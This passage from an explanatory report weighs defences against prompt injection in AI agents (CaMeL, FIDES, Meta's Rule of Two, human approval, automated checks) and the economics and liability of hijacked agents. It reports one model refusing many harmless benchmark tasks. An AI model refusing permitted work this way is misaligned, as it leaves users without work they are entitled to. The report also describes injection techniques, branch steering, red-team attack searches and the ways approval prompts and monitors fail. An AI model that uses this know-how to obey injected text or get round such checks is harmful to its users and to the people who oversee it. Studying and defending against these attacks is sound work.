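5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against rules that programmers wrote in advance. One rule might block payments to an account number that came from an email unless the user confirms it.

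If the email contains an injected instruction to forward the user's inbox, the agent won't follow it, because the program has no step for forwarding mail. This guarantee doesn't depend on a model resisting the injection, so more persuasive wording wouldn't help an attacker.

But the email can still supply a false account number, and only a rule in step 5 would stop the payment. The email can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs, for example by claiming that the invoice is overdue. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Like AttriGuard, CaMeL can't ensure that what the agent tells its user is true.

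The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that one protected agent can pass a stranger's text as part of its instructions to another agent, which then treats the text as coming from its user. These attacks succeeded in at most 0.5% of test cases on any model, and in none once the researchers made agents send instructions and data separately.

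### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much work agents got done under CaMeL. They used AgentDojo's tasks, divided among teams of agents, and a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL | Industrial tasks, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks, CaMeL |
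|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

Fable 5's AgentDojo scores are low because it refused many harmless tasks, possibly because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its score fell only from 91% to 84%.

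Most failures came from having to plan everything in advance. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds it needs another one, it can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Stronger models generally lost less performance, presumably because they better anticipate what they will find. The researchers had switched off the rules in step 5, so the table shows only the effect of planning in advance, and strict rules could block more tasks.

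Small models did much worse. In Xu and colleagues' test, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59% to 25%, and on one model 68% of CaMeL's programs wouldn't run. It also reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 in 13,935 test cases. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in its own rerun of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

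CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's usefulness by 13 percentage points. None of the attacks on AgentDojo's tasks succeeded even without CaMeL, but those attacks were fixed, and adaptive ones have succeeded against GPT-5.5. For a strong model, the main reason to use CaMeL is to guard against stronger attacks than the usual tests include.

### What CaMeL adds to the computing bill

CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per task in Xu and colleagues' test, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a slightly smaller increase on GPT-4o, which read 2.8 times as many tokens and wrote 2.7 times as many on the median task. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an additional 66,000 tokens would cost at least 53 cents per task. A strong model would probably need fewer extra tokens, since the small models in the test used many of theirs to repair broken programs. *ToolFence* (2026)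 also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

Much of this expense seems avoidable. Xu and colleagues built a cheaper system, CapLite, which lets an agent send or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 test cases, and CapLite used 17,000 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent. But it completed just 28% of ordinary tasks, about the same as CaMeL. It also couldn't pay the plumber without asking the user, because the account number appears only in the email.

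Agents that operate a computer through the screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to allow for whatever might appear on it. Foerster and colleagues got CaMeL to work by having it write programs with many fallback branches. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo's tasks, and the protected agent used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. The researchers' headline figure, that CaMeL retains up to 57% of performance, counts tasks completed within five attempts and assumes someone can tell which attempt worked.

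The rules in step 5 are also hard to apply to these agents. A rule can restrict a tool that sends money, but a click might send money or close a window, depending on what is on the screen.

### FIDES and the Rule of Two

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data, but it lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the results of the last one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the planner may lose permission to take risky actions once it has read untrusted text. FIDES therefore hides such text from the planner and has another model extract only the details the planner needs, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.

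With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both ran on GPT-4o, because it could act more freely. Its added complexity reduced its usefulness by 6.3% when enforcement was off.

Foerster and colleagues later adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer. Within five attempts, FIDES completed 67% of 60 tasks and CaMeL completed 65%, but FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because it sent the planner the whole history at every step. If a task cost 20 cents without protection, it would cost about 38 cents with CaMeL and $5.90 with FIDES.

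Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guideline that developers can apply without new software. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three powers, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- reading text from untrusted sources
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

Cline's agent in effect had all three, because it read strangers' bug reports, ran commands and could be made to expose the company's publishing credentials. Meta suggests that a web research agent could work without private data, and that an internal coding agent could avoid text from outside the company. These examples are hypothetical, and Meta gives no figures for how much work such agents complete. It also says the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as false information in an answer.

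### The costs of 41 defences

In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compared the costs of 41 published defences, including filters, retraining and limits on agents' actions.

| Kind of cost | Number of defences |
|---|---|
| Computation | 33 need more than the agent's own, including 18 that rely on another language model and 5 on a small trained model |
| Compatibility | 7 need large changes to the agent's design, 8 need changes to its prompts, 4 need a different model and 22 simply plug in |
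| Human help | 10 need a person to step in |
| Lost usefulness | 34 can't support tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads |

Costa and colleagues give a test for the tasks in the last row. A planner can choose the tool calls in advance if the same calls would work whatever the data contain. This is possible for "send my manager a summary of today's emails" but not for "do the jobs on my to-do list", because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list.

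The survey counts CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the seven exceptions. Progent is also an exception, but it completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks when Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o-mini. It ran faster than the unprotected agent because it often stopped early. Progent blocked nearly all attempts to make the agent use the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that changed the data given to the right one.

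### What human approval costs

A person can allow risky actions that a fixed rule would block, which preserves some of the agent's usefulness. But people get used to saying yes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them.

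Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

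Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a programmer paid $50 an hour spends five seconds on each request. Answering 1,000 requests costs $69, and at the testers' detection rate the company pays about $510 for each dangerous command it stops. If the agent asks only about the 20 most serious actions and the programmer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews cost about $8. Even if the programmer catches only half of the dangerous commands, each one stopped costs $17. Claude Code's users seem to review bigger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although they may be rejecting bad plans rather than dangerous ones.

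Frequent permission requests also defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work while its user does something else, so many people turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands. The alternative is to run the agent in an isolated environment, but somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

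Anthropic's automated check avoids most of these interruptions. At businesses that adopted it, programmers who used it produced about 25% more code changes, though busier programmers may have been more likely to switch it on. The check is a language model and makes mistakes. In an early test, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

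### Do the most useful agents need more access?

The strongest argument against these limits is that people want agents to do what the limits forbid. A personal assistant that reads all of its user's email, knows their finances and pays their bills has all three powers in Meta's rule. Meta admits that the rule is a poor fit for some of the most sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The Claude Code users who switched off permission requests evidently thought the convenience was worth the risk.

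The usual reply is that narrow agents can meet much of the demand. An agent that searches for flats needs to read listings and return a shortlist, but it doesn't need access to its user's email or bank account. Foerster and colleagues argue that even computer tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than people assume, since a good planner can anticipate most of it. GPT-5.5's results under CaMeL also suggest that a strong model can do most of its work within strict limits.

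But these results come from benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues warn that the commonly used ones contain few tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads, which makes designs like CaMeL look better than they are. Nobody seems to have measured what share of people's real requests a narrow agent could handle.

Whether a limit is worth its cost depends on what a hijacked agent could do. Suppose a completed task is worth $2 to the user. If CaMeL reduces completion by 13 percentage points, as it did for GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo's tasks, and adds 53 cents in tokens, it costs about 80 cents per task. If one task in 1,000 involves a hostile text and 2% of those texts would otherwise succeed, CaMeL prevents one successful attack in every 50,000 tasks, at a cost of $40,000. That is far too much to protect a search for a flat, but it could be worth paying for an agent that can reach the credentials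 for software with millions of users. Removing access that an agent never needed costs almost nothing, so it makes sense even when a hijacked agent could do little harm.

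## Does the balance change as models improve?

Removing an agent's access to a resource protects that resource however good the attacker's model is. Hardening the agent doesn't guarantee this, and both sides get better models every few months. A newer model can be harder to hijack, but attackers can also use it to write better injections. In a Google DeepMind test, the model that best resisted attack was also the best attacker.

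### Google DeepMind's test

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios. In each, the agent has tools for two unrelated jobs. The user asks for something that needs only one set of tools, and the attacker injects instructions to make the agent use the other. In one scenario, the user books a chemistry lesson, and the attack succeeds if the agent enters a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health record.

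The attacker's goals in this test are harmless, whereas most earlier tests used harmful ones. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, yet follow the same stranger's instruction to recommend a flat. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but an attacker who gets an agent to do all three can demand a ransom from the owner.

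An AI attacker could make at most 320 queries per scenario and couldn't see the target's reasoning. The Gemini models ran without the filters Google uses in its products. The table shows how often each target resisted the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon. The last three targets are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Target | Scenarios resisted, first 150 queries | Scenarios resisted, full budget |
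|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Attacks from Gray Swan's contests now work on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time, so a developer who tested only with those attacks might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

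Longer searches were more efficient against Argon. The attacker broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the last 170. If every failed search used its whole budget, the attacker needed roughly 700 to 900 queries per success. Stopping every search at 150 would have raised that to between 1,000 and 1,150. Stopping early saved money against GPT-5.5 in the searches described earlier, but it would have made each success against Argon more expensive. Kurakin and colleagues don't publish the cost of the searches.

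Only one test was run with Google's product defences switched on, and its target was the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. GLM-5.3, attacking with 25 queries per scenario, succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In the main test, without those defences, it succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios. But there it had 150 queries and only had to get the model to take harmless actions, so we can't tell how much the defences contributed to the difference. We also don't know how Argon would have done with them.

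### Harder targets, better attackers

The next table pits the four Gemini models against each other. It shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted 150 queries.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
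| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The table supports both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. Argon resists attacks far more often than 3.6 Flash, whichever model attacks, but every target does worst when Argon is the attacker.

The diagonal, where each model attacks itself, shows what would happen if both sides always had the same model. Resistance there goes from 17% to 82%, 73% and 87%. Nearly all of the defenders' overall gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Those two models were about equally good at attacking, so general ability can't explain why 3.7 Flash was so much harder to break. The open-weight models also do well on ordinary ability tests but resist almost no attacks. A better model seems to become harder to attack only if its developer works on its resistance.

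A company that keeps its agent on an old model can lose more than half of the agent's protection when attackers switch to a stronger model. An agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash resists attacks 73% of the time when attackers use the same model and 34% of the time when they use Argon.

The evidence that better models make stronger attackers comes largely from Argon, since the three Flash models were hard to tell apart. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models with more general hacking skill are also better at writing injections. On ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, Argon scored 87%, and the four other attackers they compared scored between 22% and 54%. Five models are too few to establish a link. If there is one, injections will probably keep improving, because hacking ability is still rising fast. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI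 models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the country's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Who can attack with the strongest models?

Kurakin and colleagues used Argon with its safety filters switched off. A criminal who pays to use Argon would have to get past those filters, and Google might notice hundreds of failed injections. Open-weight models avoid both problems, because criminals can run them on their own machines.

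The NCSC reported in November that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sometimes let attackers use models that run on a developer's servers. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says dozens of groups now leave decisions to AI agents, which often run on older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

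Those attacks targeted ordinary computer systems connected to the internet. They show that criminals can get capable models and run them cheaply, but not that criminals use these models to write injections.

Open models are already good enough to attack weak targets. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 90% of scenarios within 150 queries, but Argon in only about 3%. The Flash models didn't break Argon at all in the table above, although 3.8 Flash broke it in about 1% of scenarios in another set of results from the same study. With around 100 scenarios, the difference between zero and three successful attacks could be chance.

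Attackers might make up for a weaker model by running it more. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that tests security with AI, says cheap models given more time can now overtake expensive ones at hacking (Johnson, 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). But extra attempts help only if each has a reasonable chance of success. Against Argon, about 15,000 queries by 3.8 Flash produced at most one success.

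Attackers can also wait for open models to catch up. Pensar guesses in *You Will Be Outspent on Tokens* (2026) that open models trail the best models by about nine months. The gap may be shorter for some tasks. Lawfare describes an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

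Suppose open models trail the newest models by nine months. A company that moves its agent to the newest model every six months will always be ahead of the open models. A company that keeps the same model for two years will spend the last 15 months exposed to attackers who can use free, open models at least as strong as its own.

### What each side gains

Developers have their strongest models before anyone else does, so they can use them to attack the next product before its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

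Developers can also see inside their models, and Kurakin and colleagues measured how much this helps in finding weaknesses. When 3.8 Flash attacked Argon, it broke 8% of scenarios within 150 queries if it could read Argon's reasoning, and none if it couldn't. Against another copy of 3.8 Flash, reading the reasoning raised the share from 27% to 39%. A developer can always test its own model this way, whereas outsiders usually can't. But anyone who downloads an open model can read its reasoning, so its developer has no such advantage.

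Finally, a developer can spread the cost of this work over all its users. AI also speeds up repairs to ordinary code, including code that might let data leave an agent. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Attackers still have the advantage of moving second, and they may get a better attacking model while the released one stays the same.

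Attackers can also target the weakest agent. Argon's resistance does not protect a company whose agent runs on a model that attacks succeed against in 99% of scenarios. That company has to rely on limiting what its agent can do.

Attackers need only a few successes. If 1% of attacks succeed, a criminal who attacks 1,000 companies once each can expect ten victims, and a company that is attacked 69 times has an even chance of having an agent hijacked at least once.

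Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives another reason to expect attackers to gain more, at least for now. Attackers' software gets immediate, clear feedback on whether an attack worked, which helps automated tools learn. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and a mistake on a live system can do as much damage as an attack, so they need a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

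Chismon was writing about computer systems in general, and the argument is weaker for prompt injection. A developer who hardens a model can see clearly whether the agent obeys an injection, and a mistake in training harms no customer if the developer catches it before release. But the broker with the flat listing may never learn why no tenant called. Chismon's point still applies to defences that act on live agents, such as a filter that might discard an email the user needs.

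### Will defenders be outspent?

Pensar, which sells automated security testing, argues that defenders will lose any contest over who can buy more computing power, now that attackers mostly need money rather than skilled people. Pensar estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network for $12,000 to $17,000 per success, including the cost of failed attempts. It also argues that a hundred strangers who each spend a few hundred dollars on the same target might search it for weaknesses more thoroughly than its owner can.

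But attackers who want money can't keep spending more than they earn. If a company's agents give access to $20,000 worth of things thieves can sell, thieves as a group will lose money once they spend more than $20,000 attacking the agents. The company may stand to lose far more than that. Cline and its users, for example, lost time and money to an attacker who apparently gained nothing. So a company often has reason to spend more on defense than all the thieves together spend on attacks. This limit on spending doesn't apply to spies and vandals, who don't need to make a profit.

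A British government trial suggests that the computing itself is cheap. Nine organisations used AI models to search their published code for flaws, and in a month they found 407, some of which they had already dealt with in other ways. The model fees came to £13,000, or about £32 per flaw (Government Cyber Coordination Centre, *When AI Leaves the Lab*). One serious flaw let a stranger run commands by posting a comment on GitHub. This was similar to what happened to Cline, but didn't depend on fooling a language model. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

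Since the code was public, attackers could have run the same search for about the same price. But the organisations also had to check what the models found, and the models produced findings much faster than people could check them. If each finding took an expert two hours at £40 an hour, checking cost about £33,000, two and a half times as much as the computing.

Defenders are therefore more likely to run short of staff than of computing. Pensar's remedy is to give the defender's AI the company's documents and code, so that it wastes less effort on unlikely flaws. That should also reduce the checking, if it produces fewer false alarms. Most companies can leave much of the search for injections to the developer of the model they use.

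### How much protection is worth buying?

Even a company that could outspend every attacker shouldn't necessarily do so. In the simple model from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), each extra dollar of protection prevents less loss than the one before, so a company should stop spending when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

In one of their examples, a company that does nothing expects to lose $400,000. If it spends *z* on protection, it expects to lose

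> $400,000 / (1 + z / $100,000)

The first $100,000 spent on defence halves the loss to $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only $67,000 more, so the company should stop at $100,000 and accept that its defences will sometimes fail. If the company expects to lose $200,000 without protection, it should spend about $41,000. If it expects to lose $80,000, it should spend nothing, because the first dollar would save only 80 cents.

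We can use the same formula to ask what better models would do. They might double the number of attacks, make each dollar of protection twice as effective, or both.

| Change | Best spending | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Twice as many attacks | $183,000 | $283,000 | $466,000 |
| Protection twice as effective | $91,000 | $141,000 | $233,000 |
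| Both | $150,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |

Defenders can fall behind even if their tools improve as fast as the attackers' do. In the last row, attack and defence have improved by the same factor, but the company is still $50,000 worse off. Protection would have to become nearly three times as effective to keep the company's total cost at $300,000 when attacks double.

The exact amounts depend on the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of curves, the best spending never exceeds 37% of the expected loss. They still recommend this ceiling with AI-driven attacks in mind, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and justify spending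 up to 50%, and others that justify almost 100% under slightly looser conditions. Nobody seems to have measured the curve for AI agents, so a company has no good reason to treat 37% as a limit.

Gordon and Loeb also show that very vulnerable things may not be worth protecting if spending a lot of money would make them only slightly safer. An agent whose model resists only 1% of attacks might be an example. Its owner would probably do better to switch models or remove the agent's access to anything valuable than to buy more filters.

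The model leaves out two things that matter for agents. It treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but attackers who meet a well-protected agent may move on to another company's agent, so the first company is safer but total losses may not fall. It also leaves out the chance of many companies suffering losses at once, which could happen if one injection works on an AI model they all use.

### Who pays when someone hijacks an agent?

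The calculation changes if the company bears only part of the loss. Suppose $300,000 of the $400,000 falls on its customers. The company then considers only its own $100,000 loss. By the same formula, the first dollar it spends saves it only a dollar, and each later dollar saves it less. It has no reason to spend anything, although spending $100,000 would leave the company and its customers $100,000 better off in total. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the model that counts other people's losses for this reason.

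Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that security often fails because the people who could prevent a loss aren't the ones who suffer it. His example was disputed cash withdrawals, which American banks had to refund unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could often leave the customer to pay. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

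An AI agent's developer can harden the model, and the company that deploys it can limit its powers. Users can do much less, yet contracts often leave them with most of the loss. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the user's last 12 months of fees. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI if a hijacked agent emptied their bank account. The bank might refund the money, but it could argue that the user had authorised the agent to make payments.

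Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Separate cyber insurance may still cover a hijacking, depending on its wording.

No court seems to have decided who pays when a stranger hijacks an agent. In the nearest well-known ruling, from 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling suggests that companies will be held responsible for their agents' mistakes, but nobody had tampered with that chatbot, and the tribunal didn't consider whether its developer should share the cost.

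When there is no clear rule on who is liable, the people harmed tend to bear the loss. Cline's users had to remove the unwanted program from their own machines. The tenant with a distorted shortlist doesn't know there is anything to claim for.

Making model developers pay for all the damage would give the companies that deploy agents less reason to be careful. Cline's agent, for example, was easy to hijack because of Cline's own mistakes in setting it up, yet Anthropic would have to cover the damage. By Anderson's reasoning, each company should pay for what it could have prevented, though a court might struggle to tell whether a weak model or a careless set-up was to blame.

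Developers have some reason to protect people whose losses they don't bear, because business customers can compare published test results and switch to a model that is harder to hijack. But the risk of losing customers only encourages developers to prevent attacks that customers notice or test for, and it gives them little reason to prevent distorted shortlists.
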